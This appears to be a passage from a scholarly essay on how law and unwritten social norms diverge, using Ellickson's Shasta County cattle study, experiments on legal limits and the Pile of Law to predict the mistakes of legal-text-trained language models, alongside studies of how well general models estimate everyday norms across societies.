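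Grain merchants may not be typical. They deal with one another repeatedly, have detailed trade rules and can count on arbitrators who know the business, so their preference for strict decisions doesn't show that a paving company in Hawaii shares it. Even if the company does, Bernstein's argument is a strong objection to courts enforcing flexible norms as authority, because merchants may not want them enforced, but a weaker objection to using the same opinions as evidence, since Bernstein accepts that merchants follow flexible norms while they are on good terms. A reader could learn those norms from testimony about a course of dealing, provided she did not assume that merchants would also want a judge to impose them.

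A more basic doubt is whether courts identify customs correctly. The usual defence of the Code is that relying on custom saves the parties from writing everything down without causing judges to make many more mistakes. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) studied the trade usage cases decided under the Code between 1970 and 2007 and concluded that the factual assumptions behind this defence were highly questionable. The witnesses who know most about a local custom often work for one of the parties, and each party has an interest in describing the custom favourably.

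### How a law can change a norm

Law can affect behaviour through its meaning, apart from the penalties it threatens. Legal scholars call this law's expressive function. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in a 1996 article. One of his examples was the rule that owners must clean up after their dogs. The police hardly ever enforce it, but it can change how people see owners who don't clean up, and passers-by may feel more entitled to complain.

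Scholars disagree about how law changes norms. McAdams, whose point about elections Nay relies on, argues that a law can inform people about the attitudes of others. If a legislature bans smoking in restaurants, a smoker may infer that more people dislike smoke than she had thought. Robert Cooter thinks that many people feel obliged to obey the law because it is the law, so they come to disapprove of whatever it forbids. In Eric Posner's account, people show what kind of person they are by obeying or breaking the law, because breaking it can have bad consequences for them.

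Some evidence comes from actual changes in the law. When four Swiss cantons abolished the legal duty to vote, turnout fell, although the fine for not voting had mostly been less than a dollar. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, cite a survey from Britain's first months of Covid-19. After the government introduced lockdown measures, many more people believed that most others approved of social distancing, and those whose beliefs had changed this way travelled less. But laws seldom change in isolation. Governments order lockdowns amid alarming news, which could have changed people's views of social distancing without any law.

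### Experiments at the legal limit

Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying laws that draw an exact line, such as a speed limit. Driving at 71 mph is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, so without a law people should judge the two speeds almost equally. If they judge 71 mph much more harshly when the limit is 70, the law is the likely cause. The published study involved 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China.

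The 2021 working-paper version by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger describes the British and Chinese experiments in detail. The main experiment had 1,248 British participants across one student sample and two samples of the general population. They read short stories about people whose behaviour fell just inside or just outside a legal limit. Each participant saw only one version of each story, along with ten unrelated stories that helped hide the study's purpose.

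Participants rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". Most could win £30 by matching the most common answer of other participants, so they had reason to report what they thought others believed and not their own opinion. This makes the ratings a fairly direct measure of Bicchieri's normative expectations. The researchers converted them to numbers from 1 to −1, so that neighbouring points on the scale were about 0.67 apart. The average rating fell at every limit, by an amount that varied between samples:

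| Subject of the law | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to the young | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Alcohol in a driver's blood | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speed on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

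Some of each fall could reflect the slight difference in behaviour, so the researchers also estimated the jump at the limit separately from any gradual slope on either side of it:

rating = α + β₁*d* + β₂*I* + β₃*dI*.

Here *d* is the distance from the limit, *I* is 1 if the behaviour was illegal and 0 if it was legal, and β₂ is the jump. In the general population, the jump was between 0.80 and 1.14 for the first three laws and between 0.46 and 0.59 for the two driving laws. Among students, the jump for speeding was too small to distinguish from zero.

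Lane and colleagues explain the jump with a model based on Posner's idea. In a simplified version, a shopkeeper gains 10 from a sale that does 2 units of harm to others, and his concern for others, θ, is between 0 and 10. He makes the sale if his discomfort, 2θ, is less than his gain, so every shopkeeper with θ below 5 sells. If the sale is illegal and carries an expected penalty of 4, his gain falls to 6 and only shopkeepers with θ below 3 sell. If all values of θ are equally common, the average θ among those who sell drops from 2.5 to 1.5. Customers who see an illegal sale can therefore infer that the seller is less considerate, even though the sale does no more harm. The full model also includes the shopkeeper's wish to be well thought of, which adds to the effect because a conviction makes his behaviour known to strangers.

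A separate experiment with 2,767 people supported this explanation. Participants thought that a person who had barely broken one of the first three laws was less likely to keep a promise or return excess change than someone who had barely complied with it. They also thought the lawbreaker was less likely to volunteer for a charity, but this difference was smaller. The effects were generally weaker for the driving laws.

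Any number mentioned in the story might have produced a jump. To check this, the researchers told another 1,554 people about unofficial limits, such as a petition to raise the motorway limit to 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, they found no significant jump at the unofficial limit. One test, on drink-driving, showed a jump about as large as the one at the legal limit. In the other two, the change was much smaller than at the legal limit, and one of these changes, on speeding, was in the wrong direction.

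These are large effects for such small differences in behaviour, but the design restricts what they can show about everyday life. Every story made clear what the limit was and that the person knew which side of it they were on, so the experiments measured what people think of someone who knowingly breaks the law. They also measured only the jump at the limit, which could be the same whether a law made people more critical of all fast driving or had no effect on their general view of it.

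### Why the match varies from one domain to another

The differences between laws matter as much as the average effect. British participants thought that drivers often exceed the limits by accident and that the police have trouble measuring the offence accurately, and those who held these views tended to show smaller jumps. This fits the model, because an accidental breach reveals little about a person's character. Among 248 Chinese students, by contrast, speeding and undeclared cash produced the largest jumps, and the drink-driving limit had no significant effect. A law's influence in one country is therefore a poor guide to the influence of a similar law in another.

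Differences between groups within a country may be smaller. In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) ran similar experiments with more than 4,000 people in Florida and Texas, varying the race or gender of the people in the stories. They again found that laws generally had strong effects on norms. The effect depended significantly on race or gender in only one of 12 stories, in which making gun ownership illegal increased disapproval of black owners more than of white owners.

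The severity of a legal penalty is also hard to interpret. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a government may know more than its citizens about how willing people are to do the right thing. If punishment is costly, the government should then set a milder penalty than it otherwise would, because a harsh one would suggest that most people won't do the right thing unless forced. If it instead knows more about how much harm an act does, it should set a harsher penalty to convey that harm. A light fine could therefore indicate a strong norm or a minor harm. The model describes what a well-informed government should do, and real legislatures may set penalties for other reasons, but it gives a reason not to treat the length of a prison sentence as a measure of public disapproval.

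Since norms shape law and law shapes norms, the two should agree more often than they would by chance. If they agree closely, predicting norms from legal text does not require knowing which caused the other. The direction of causation matters when the law changes, because an already existing norm that a statute recorded may survive the statute's repeal, while a norm that depended on the statute may weaken.

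Law can have little direct influence on people who don't know it. Shoppers and shopkeepers know there is a minimum age for buying alcohol, so the law can affect how they judge a sale. Most of the workers Kim surveyed in Missouri did not know the at-will rule, so it could hardly have taught them that unfair dismissal was acceptable. Even if a developer found that statutes predicted attitudes to selling alcohol to teenagers, they would have no reason to expect statutes to predict attitudes to dismissal equally well.

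## What a model trained mainly on legal text would miss and distort

Developers train large general-purpose language models on far more than law. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes 8 terabytes of openly licensed text for training such models, about thirty times the size of the Pile of Law. General training data also includes court opinions, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, among its open datasets. The gap between law and social norms therefore matters most where developers give law more weight than it has in ordinary pretraining.

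### Where law could outweigh other text

The simplest case is a specialised legal model. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compares several, including CustomLegalBERT, whose developers trained it from scratch on only American court decisions, about 3.4 million of them. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers began by collecting about 11 million legal documents. Models of this kind fill in missing words and sort passages into categories. They don't hold conversations, so people are unlikely to ask them how to treat a neighbour.

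Developers can also take a general model and train it further on legal text. *LegalMidm* (2026) describes a Korean model trained further on about 773 million tokens (words or parts of words) of legal material and 1.57 billion tokens of general web text, so law made up only about a third of the further training. Developers often mix in general text because a model trained only on new material can lose some of what it learned earlier. The general text probably also helps the model keep some of what it learned about everyday life.

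A third possibility is to use law in tuning, for example by having an AI judge score answers by how well they fit the relevant statutes. A model that learned from pretraining that ranchers apologise for stray cattle could then learn in tuning that an answer about liability scores higher. Law can also enter while a model is in use. Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems could consult regularly updated databases of local law before acting. In both cases, a small amount of legal text could outweigh a much larger amount of other text.

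The people most likely to use a legal-help system already have a problem with a landlord, an employer or a neighbour. They may ask only what the law is, but what they do next will often depend on whether the answer also covers how people usually handle such problems.

### The Pile of Law

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, assembled about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources. They wanted to support legal tasks that could improve access to justice, and to study how courts and governments decide what to keep private. The collection covers much more than statutes, but a few kinds of document dominate it:

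| Source | Size | Share | What it records of ordinary conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court opinions | 79 GB | 31% | The facts of disputes, as judges describe them |
| US court filings | 70 GB | 27% | Each side's arguments and some of its evidence |
| Business contracts | 56 GB | 22% | What each side may demand of the other |
| Veterans' benefit appeals | 18 GB | 7% | Daily life with an injury or illness, as part of a claim |
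| US state codes | 9 GB | 4% | Very little |
| Congressional hearings | 8 GB | 3% | Testimony on matters before Congress |
| Letters of the American founders | 0.6 GB | 0.2% | The manners of a few eighteenth-century politicians |
| Online legal-advice posts | 0.4 GB | 0.2% | People's own accounts of their troubles |

The posts come from two Reddit forums, r/legaladvice and r/legaladviceofftopic. Henderson and colleagues added them because most legal language is hard for lay people to understand and doesn't clearly answer simple questions. They removed posts containing profanity and kept only those with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes. About 147,000 posts remained, roughly 0.16% of the collection.

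No legal institution produced the posts, so strictly speaking they aren't legal text, but they may be the best source in the collection on everyday norms. Someone who asks whether her neighbour can park across her drive usually explains what happened and why it annoyed her. The profanity filter probably removed some of the angriest accounts. The answers are less useful, since people who give legal advice mostly explain what the law allows.

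The contracts are also less representative than their volume suggests. Many come from EDGAR, the database where American public companies file their important agreements. The manufacturers Macaulay studied negotiated large deals in detail but barely read the printed forms for routine orders. A collection built from company filings therefore covers the part of business where written terms matter most.

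Most of the collection is American, partly because of licensing. The main online database of British and Irish judgments, for example, forbids users to store its pages.

Newer collections are larger. MultiLegalPile, a multilingual collection that Niklaus and colleagues published in 2024, holds 689 gigabytes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025), the Pile of Law, which had grown to 292 gigabytes, makes up 42 per cent of MultiLegalPile. Another 26 per cent comes from the European Union's database of legal documents, and 15 per cent is legal material from a general crawl of the web. The additions cover the laws of many more countries, but mostly in the same kinds of document.

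### How norms drop out of the record

An unwritten norm can enter legal text only if following or breaking it leads someone to write something down. Some norms regularly do, and a model can learn them. For example, American courts sometimes let people sue under a pseudonym such as "Jane Doe" in sensitive enough cases. Henderson and colleagues took about 500 paragraphs containing such a pseudonym and made versions with ordinary names. A model trained on the Pile of Law favoured the pseudonym by about three points more than a standard model did, on a measure of how likely each version was.

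In another experiment, they trained a small model to predict when the Board of Immigration Appeals would replace an applicant's name with initials. They then added single sentences to unrelated biographies. A mention of asylum or torture made the model more likely to choose initials, and a mention of a crime made it less likely. These effects broadly matched the federal regulations, although nobody had given the model the rule.

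Legal text is a good record of some social norms of the people who produce it, because judges and officials follow those norms in what they write. Ranchers follow theirs by telephone, which leaves no such record. But the norms of judges and officials can differ from everyone else's. American courts publish the names of people in ordinary civil cases because they value openness, while German courts leave out all identifying details. A model that learned about privacy from American judgments might classify it as acceptable to tell the whole street that a neighbour had been sued over a debt.

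Where writing happens mainly when people quarrel, the record can also reverse the proportions of what they do. Let *c* be the share of incidents in which the victim makes a claim, *s* the chance that a claim leaves a document in the collection, and *t* the chance that a tolerated incident does. The share of claims among the documents is then

*cs* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*t*).

Suppose victims make a claim in only 1 per cent of cases, and that one claim in 20 leaves a document, compared with one tolerated incident in 100,000. Claims would then account for about 98 per cent of the documents. A reader who knew how often claims and tolerated incidents each leave a document could correct for this, but legal text gives little indication of either rate. Miller and Sarat needed a household survey to find out how many grievances led to a court filing.

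Rights that people seldom use cause a related problem. A treatise might state that a landowner may seize a stray animal and recover the cost of feeding it. The sentence is accurate as law, but it could also describe what landowners do, and it doesn't show how often they do it.

Publishing an opinion in every dispute would not solve this, because people who follow a norm usually have no dispute for a judge to decide. When disputes did arise, judges would mostly apply the law, and a judge who ruled that a cattle owner owed nothing would have no need to mention that his neighbours thought he should apologise.

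Scholars have written some of these norms down. A model trained on legal text that included law reviews could learn the Shasta County ranchers' norms from Ellickson's article in the *Stanford Law Review*. But researchers have studied only a few communities this closely, and a model would have little evidence of how far their findings apply elsewhere.

### The stray cow

Suppose a neighbour's cow wanders on its own onto an unfenced pasture in Shasta County and eats $50 worth of grass before anyone notices. The table compares the law with what Ellickson found among the landowners. The last column contains predictions about a model trained mainly on legal text, not results from an actual model.

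| | Legal answer | Neighbours' answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open range | The owner owes nothing for the grass. The landowner may drive the cow off with reasonable force. | The owner is responsible for his animal. He should fetch it promptly and apologise. The landowner should telephone him and put up with the loss. | The model asks too little of the owner, telling him that he has no obligation. |
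| Closed range | The owner must pay for the grass, even if he was careful. The landowner may seize the cow as security. | The same as in open range. | The model invites too much claiming, telling the landowner to record the damage and send a bill. |

In closed range, the model would be right that the owner is responsible, but wrong about how his neighbour would expect to deal with the problem. In open range, it would be wrong about who is responsible. A user who saw only the closed-range answer might conclude that the model understood local norms well.

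The legal answer also depends on exactly where the cow was found. A 1981 county map showed 28 areas that the supervisors had closed. To answer correctly, a system would need that map and the cow's position, and Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data to decide which law applies. The neighbours, however, followed the same norm on both sides of every boundary. A system that followed the law perfectly would therefore give different advice to two ranchers a few hundred yards apart, even though they expected the same things of each other.

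A model trained on millions of American judicial opinions could easily get the law wrong too, because it would have seen far more about negligence than about stray cattle. It might make the same mistake about closed range as the county's legal specialists.

A reward based only on legal liability would also produce the two errors. Nay describes public law as a source of values for particular actions in particular situations. Suppose fetching the cow costs its owner $15 in time and fuel, leaving aside his wish to have the animal back. In open range, he owes nothing if he leaves it, so a system maximising this reward for him would leave it there. In closed range, he owes $50 if he leaves it, so the system would fetch it. A system acting for the landowner would demand the $50 in closed range, because the reward assigns no value to staying on good terms. Nay does not propose so crude a reward,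 and wants the law to be one source of guidance among several. But the other sources would have to account for all the value of the neighbours' relationship.

### Permission mistaken for approval

In law, an act is permitted if no rule forbids it, but in ordinary conversation "it's fine to do that" usually means that nobody will mind. A model that learned from legal text could tell someone that an act is fine because it's legal, when they were asking whether anyone would mind. The open-range answer makes this mistake, and so would telling someone that it's fine to stare at strangers on a train.

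A model trained mainly on legal text can also mistake a legal minimum for the customary standard. California's statute defined a lawful barbed-wire fence as one with three strands, a definition that had hardly changed since 1919. Ellickson found that ranchers customarily used at least four in their boundary fences. A newcomer who asked such a model what sort of fence to build might put up one that satisfied the statute but looked substandard to the neighbors.

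Many questions could be about the law, social norms or both. Someone who asks "Can I let my cattle graze the hill above the Smiths' place?" may want to know whether it is legal, whether the Smiths would mind, or both. A careful adviser would address both. A model trained mainly on legal text would learn to answer "can I?" with an account of legal rights. This is a habit of answering as well as a gap in knowledge, so it could affect even a model that had learned the relevant norm from other sources.

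### Rights mistaken for the usual response

Legal text describes what people are entitled to do when something goes wrong, which a model could mistake for what they normally do. Under California law, for instance, some victims of straying cattle could seize the animals, notify the state's Director of Agriculture and, if they met certain conditions, have the animals sold to pay for the damage and the feed. They could also ask a court for an order against future trespasses.

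John Woodbury, an alfalfa farmer, had more reason than most to use his rights, because cattle came into his fields almost every week in 1973. He called his county supervisor dozens of times and pressed for a change in the law, but he never asked the cattle's owners for money. Only one rancher told Ellickson that he had paid a claim for the cost of keeping his strays, and that rancher considered the request a "cheap move".

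A model that expected people to use their rights would have wrongly predicted that Woodbury would bring a claim against the ranchers. It would also have missed his calls to the supervisor, which were a form of pressure that no trespass statute describes.

A model could learn the same lesson on a much larger scale from contracts, which make up more than a fifth of the Pile of Law. The purchasing agents in Macaulay's study expected to cancel orders without paying the lost profit they legally owed. A model advising a small manufacturer might correctly calculate what a customer owed for a cancelled order and draft a polite demand for it. If the manufacturer sent the demand, the customer might pay but stop ordering.

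Such advice can help people who put up with losses because they don't know their rights or are afraid to use them. A tenant whose landlord keeps her deposit may be better off with a model that tells her to claim it. Even if most tenants in her position say nothing, their silence doesn't show that they think the landlord is entitled to the money. The model errs when it presents a claim as the ordinary next step without saying how the other side is likely to take it.

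### Rules that nobody enforces

Legal collections contain many rules that are not in force. The Pile of Law includes about 112,000 bills proposed in Congress, most of which never became law. One of the Turkish sources in *HUKUKBERT* holds repealed regulations alongside current ones. A lawyer checks whether a rule is in force before relying on it, but a model in pretraining learns to predict the words of all these rules in the same way, unless something in the text marks which ones are in force.

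Even a court's own rejection of a rule can be hard for software to recognise. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court quoted a law that made interracial marriage a crime and struck it down. Henderson and colleagues tested four automatic filters for offensive text, and all four scored the quotation as more offensive than a sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) in which the court itself denied that a descendant of slaves could be a citizen. Filtering whole documents on such scores could delete major civil rights cases and keep *Dred Scott*. The filters were much simpler than today's large models, which may be better at distinguishing quotation from endorsement.

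Rules that are still in force but rarely enforced are harder to detect. Robert Baker, Shasta County's district attorney from 1965 to 1979, could not recall a single prosecution for cattle trespass on private land, though officials did bring cases when stray animals repeatedly endangered motorists. One section of California's agricultural code forbade owners to let a bull run loose, while another required at least one bull for every 30 cows on the open range. The county's animal control officer followed the second section, which a reader could not have learned from the code.

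Driving is a more important example, because most drivers break some traffic rules and the police catch very few violations. Suppose that rolling slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction does 50 cents' worth of harm on average, that the fine is $200, and that the police catch one offender in 400. The expected penalty is then 50 cents, which equals the harm. An automated car can record everything it does, so its operator could in principle be fined for every breach. The expected penalty would then be 400 times the harm, making the rule far stricter even though its wording had not changed.

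A developer who programs a car never to break the written rule similarly makes that rule stricter. Kolt and colleagues list the required level of compliance as a design decision, with options ranging from a stated probability to a formal guarantee. A guarantee makes sense for a rule against hitting pedestrians. For a speed limit that most drivers exceed slightly, it would keep the car within the law but slower than most traffic, which would annoy the drivers behind it.

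Tesla's driver-assistance software used to let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected nobody nearby. Human drivers do this every day and seldom get a ticket. But after federal safety officials objected, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update.

Perhaps officials never approved of rolling stops but could not catch the people who made them. Or they may tolerate the practice in a person who has looked around the junction, but not in software that repeats it across thousands of cars. Either way, an accurate model of how people drive was a poor guide to what officials would accept from a machine. In this case, the developer needed to treat the law as authoritative, even if it was weak evidence of how people usually drive.

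Traffic enforcement is designed for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to.

### Expecting conflict

More than half of the Pile of Law consists of court opinions and filings, which exist because people failed to agree. The veterans' appeals add another 840,000 decisions. Henderson and colleagues note that in each of these appeals a veteran is asking for more benefits and the government is defending its earlier decision. A model's training data would therefore include many requests that the other side refused, but few that it granted informally, such as over the telephone.

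Such a model would probably overestimate how often people refuse reasonable requests, so its advice would be more guarded. It might tell the owner of the stray cow not to apologise, since lawyers often warn clients that the other side may use an apology as an admission of fault. Among Shasta landowners, the apology kept the matter small. The model might also tell the landowner to photograph the damage and put her complaint in writing, which the cow's owner could reasonably take as preparation for a lawsuit.

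Court filings are also unreliable evidence of what people believe, because lawyers describe the world in the way that most helps their clients. Henderson and colleagues note that some lawyers think they have a professional duty to use stereotypes when these may help, for instance in defending someone accused of sexual assault. A model that learned from briefs what people think of victims would be learning partly from arguments the writers didn't believe.

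A model trained on court records would also expect too many lawsuits in Shasta County and too little theft and violence. Ellickson heard that some people around Oak Run had responded to Frank Ellis's loose herds by stealing his cattle. In the county more generally, some landowners had threatened to kill trespassing animals, and two people had shot cattle. The model might have seen the case of a Mendocino County fruit grower convicted for killing livestock in his unfenced orchard without first warning the owner. But it would be less likely to have learned that many people in Shasta County thought such a killing was justified after a warning.

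A system shouldn't recommend shooting the cow because of that norm. But a cattle owner who asked about the risks of letting his animals roam would need to know about the norm, and from the statutes he would learn only that his neighbours could go to prison for shooting them.

### A test that would settle the question

These predictions follow from how legal text is produced, and a researcher could test them directly. The simplest way would be to train two copies of an open model further, one on legal text and the other on the same amount of general text, and then ask both the same questions about everyday situations.

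The questions should separate law from social norms. Some pairs would change only the law, for example by moving the cow from open to closed range. Others would keep the law the same and change what people expect, as when a customer orders clothes instead of shopping bags from a California supplier. The researcher would also need human answers, preferably from people who win money for matching the most common response, as in the experiments by Lane and colleagues. Comparing each copy with those people would involve estimating

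rating = α + β*L* + γ*N*,

where *L* is 1 if the conduct is legal and 0 if it is not, and *N* is the rating that local people give it. If legal training distorts a model's view of norms, the copy trained on law should have a larger β and a smaller γ than the other copy. It should also predict more claims and lawsuits than people actually make.

Each question should appear in two forms, one asking what someone should do and the other asking what the neighbours would expect. If the legal copy did badly only on the first form, it would have the knowledge but answer in legal terms by default, which a developer could probably correct with instructions or a little more tuning. If it did badly on both, the knowledge would be missing or inaccessible, and the developer would need other sources of text.

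Further training might have little effect, because both copies would keep most of what they had learned before. A stronger test would train models from scratch. *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* describes three models that roughly suit this test, one trained on Wikipedia, one on Wikipedia and then court decisions, and one on court decisions alone. Each has 110 million parameters and was trained for two million steps. A researcher could give each model a sentence with a missing word, about a man whose cow has eaten his neighbour's grass, and compare the probabilities of "apologised" and "denied". These models are so small that a poor result might show only that they perform badly in general, and Wikipedia is also a poor record of manners. A fairer comparison would use larger models and replace Wikipedia with a general collection that includes plenty of fiction, letters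 and conversation.

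## What language models learn about everyday norms from wider sources

The errors expected of a model trained mainly on legal text could have two causes. Legal text may record unwritten norms worse than other writing does, or all text may record them poorly, because people learn many norms by watching others and seldom write them down. In the first case, developers could correct the errors by adding novels, letters, advice columns and online conversation to the training data. In the second, adding more text of any kind would help little. The training data of large general models already includes all these kinds of writing, so researchers can investigate which cause is responsible by comparing those models' predictions with what people say is appropriate.

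### Measuring a norm

The simplest way to measure a norm is to describe a behaviour in a particular setting, such as eating on a bus, ask people how appropriate it is, and average their ratings. But the average mixes respondents' own opinions with their beliefs about what other people think, and a social norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on those beliefs. In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published a way to isolate them by paying participants to match the most common rating. Lane and colleagues later used this method in their study of legal limits.

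Suppose 100 office workers rate going home at five while colleagues are still at their desks. The scale runs from −1 for "very inappropriate" to 1 for "very appropriate", with "somewhat inappropriate" at −1/3 and "somewhat appropriate" at 1/3. In an ordinary survey, 70 workers choose "somewhat appropriate" and 30 choose "somewhat inappropriate", for an average of 0.13. The researchers then offer £10 for matching the most common answer. One worker sees nothing wrong with leaving at five, but thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that most of the others will choose "somewhat inappropriate". She can expect £8 from giving that answer and at most £2 from giving her own. If 85 workers now choose "somewhat inappropriate" and 15 choose "somewhat appropriate", the average falls to −0.23. The ordinary survey would not have revealed that the office has a norm against leaving at five, because most of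 the workers privately reject it.

Because the method rewards participants for agreeing, they could agree on something other than a norm. If a story mentions a statute, participants may pick the answer the statute suggests because they expect the others to do so. The unofficial limits that Lane and colleagues tested were a partial check on this. The method also measures only what people expect others to approve of, so finding out what they expect others to do requires a separate question.

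### Collecting norms by hand

Some researchers first tried to write everyday norms down. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 292,000 short rules of thumb. Paid online workers wrote them in response to everyday situations, many from Reddit forums and an advice column. One rule is that running a blender at five in the morning is rude. In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used this dataset and others to train Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of conduct. Its verdicts matched people's judgments in most ordinary cases, but people who tried it online soon found that small changes in wording could reverse them. The verdict on a dreadful act might be favorable if the description added that the act would make everybody happy.

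Larger general models then began to do well without such special training. In *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12,383 questions on subjects from opinions and arguments to culture and laws, and compared models' scores with those of elementary-school pupils. Earlier models had scored little better than chance, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat scored only slightly below the children. Questions with one correct answer don't measure how strongly people disapprove of something, so other researchers asked models to predict average ratings.

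### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The most striking result comes from Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, crying and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a lift and a church, to make 555 scenarios. A sample of 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these for appropriateness, from 0 to 9. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the real averages. They later repeated the study with three newer models. They also compared each model's average error with the distance between each participant's ratings and the group average:

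| Model | Average error, in points | People it outperformed | With estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, because the participants could give only whole numbers. Even so, the comparison favors the models, because the researchers asked them for the group's average but asked people for their own ratings. If half the participants rate an action 3 and half rate it 7, the average is 5 and every participant is 2 points out, even if all of them know exactly how opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard and only partly expressing a personal preference. A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating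 society's everyday norms*, dealt with the problem by having 320 people and six models estimate the norms for the same scenarios. The models still clearly did better than the average person, and combining human and model estimates worked better than either alone.

The models in the 2025 study tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between any two models' errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, but three of the four models rated it below 5, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel while people were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models underrated mumbling at the cinema, which is probably the most polite way to talk there, and overrated kissing there by 1.5 to 3 points. Strimling and colleagues suspect that films and books show couples kissing in cinemas more often than they show the people behind them getting annoyed.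 The researchers offer these explanations as guesses.

Few statutes or court opinions mention mumbling at the cinema or belching in a lift. General models still predict most ratings of such behaviour well, so text as a whole must contain much about the norms that many Americans share. Tuning, in which people judge a model's outputs, may explain some of this success, but it is also a source other than law.

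### Ninety societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, three of the same researchers then tested whether models can estimate how norms differ between countries (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

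The models greatly underestimated the differences between societies. For a typical scenario, their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The four models' average correlations with the survey were between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that a model ranked and spaced the societies perfectly.

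The weak correlation is the more serious failure. Someone who knows little about a place can reduce their errors by guessing near the general average. If a forecaster's estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, her squared errors are smallest when the estimates vary 0.3 times as much as the truth. The models' estimates varied 0.43 to 0.49 times as much, already more than their accuracy justified, so telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences wouldn't fix the problem. Better estimates would require more information about each society, or better use of the information the model already has.

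Asking in the local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers when asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second closest match.

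Accuracy also depended on the behaviour. The models did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary conduct such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over what is vulgar. A guidebook may warn visitors against kissing in public, but it is unlikely to mention how locals feel about reading a newspaper in a park. If this is right, general text has a milder form of the weakness already described in legal text, because people write about a norm only when they have a reason to.

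The survey is an imperfect benchmark because, on average, 70 per cent of each society's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. Newer models, which may do better, were available by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. The bias also extends beyond everyday manners. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on a separate study that found models overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

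### What is common, what is approved and what nobody writes down

Models can also represent some groups within a country better than others. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 legally relevant quantities, such as the length of a traffic stop. Thirteen of the questions came from Tobia's experiments. About half of the people, and all the models, gave the amount they considered reasonable. Across the whole set, the models' answers were closer to men's than to women's, to white people's than to non-white people's, to over-45s' than to younger people's, and to graduates' than to those of people with less education. The differences were modest, but they all appeared in every family of models. The study did not trace them to the training data, though people who publish a lot could easily have more influence on a model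 than people who publish little.

Text can also lead a learner to mistake what people often do for what they approve of. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) designed a system that records how often people do something separately from whether they may do it, so it can represent cheating as both frequent and forbidden. The system treats "People never eat on the bus" as a statement about frequency and "you should not eat on the bus" as a statement about what is allowed.

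Their system combines statements from different speakers using Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory but can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose two speakers' statements each justify a belief of 0.6 that eating on the bus is wrong and leave 0.4 uncommitted. The combined belief is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If nobody has said anything, all the belief stays uncommitted, so the system can distinguish ignorance about a norm from evidence that the behavior is allowed. Someone who relies on a statute book cannot make that distinction when the statutes don't mention the behavior.

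A language model has no separate entries for what people do and what they should do. Text about either adjusts the same parameters, and nothing in pretraining requires the model to keep the two apart. This may be why the appropriateness of kissing at the cinema was overrated. The appropriateness surveys test only for approval, so a model could score well on them and still predict behavior badly.

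Predicting a norm is also different from acting on it. Strimling and colleagues told each model to estimate how Americans would rate a scenario. A user who wants advice does not ask for an average rating, so the model may not apply a norm it can predict. Norms for machines sometimes differ from norms for people. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated ways of dividing £10 with another person. They considered most of the divisions slightly less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did.

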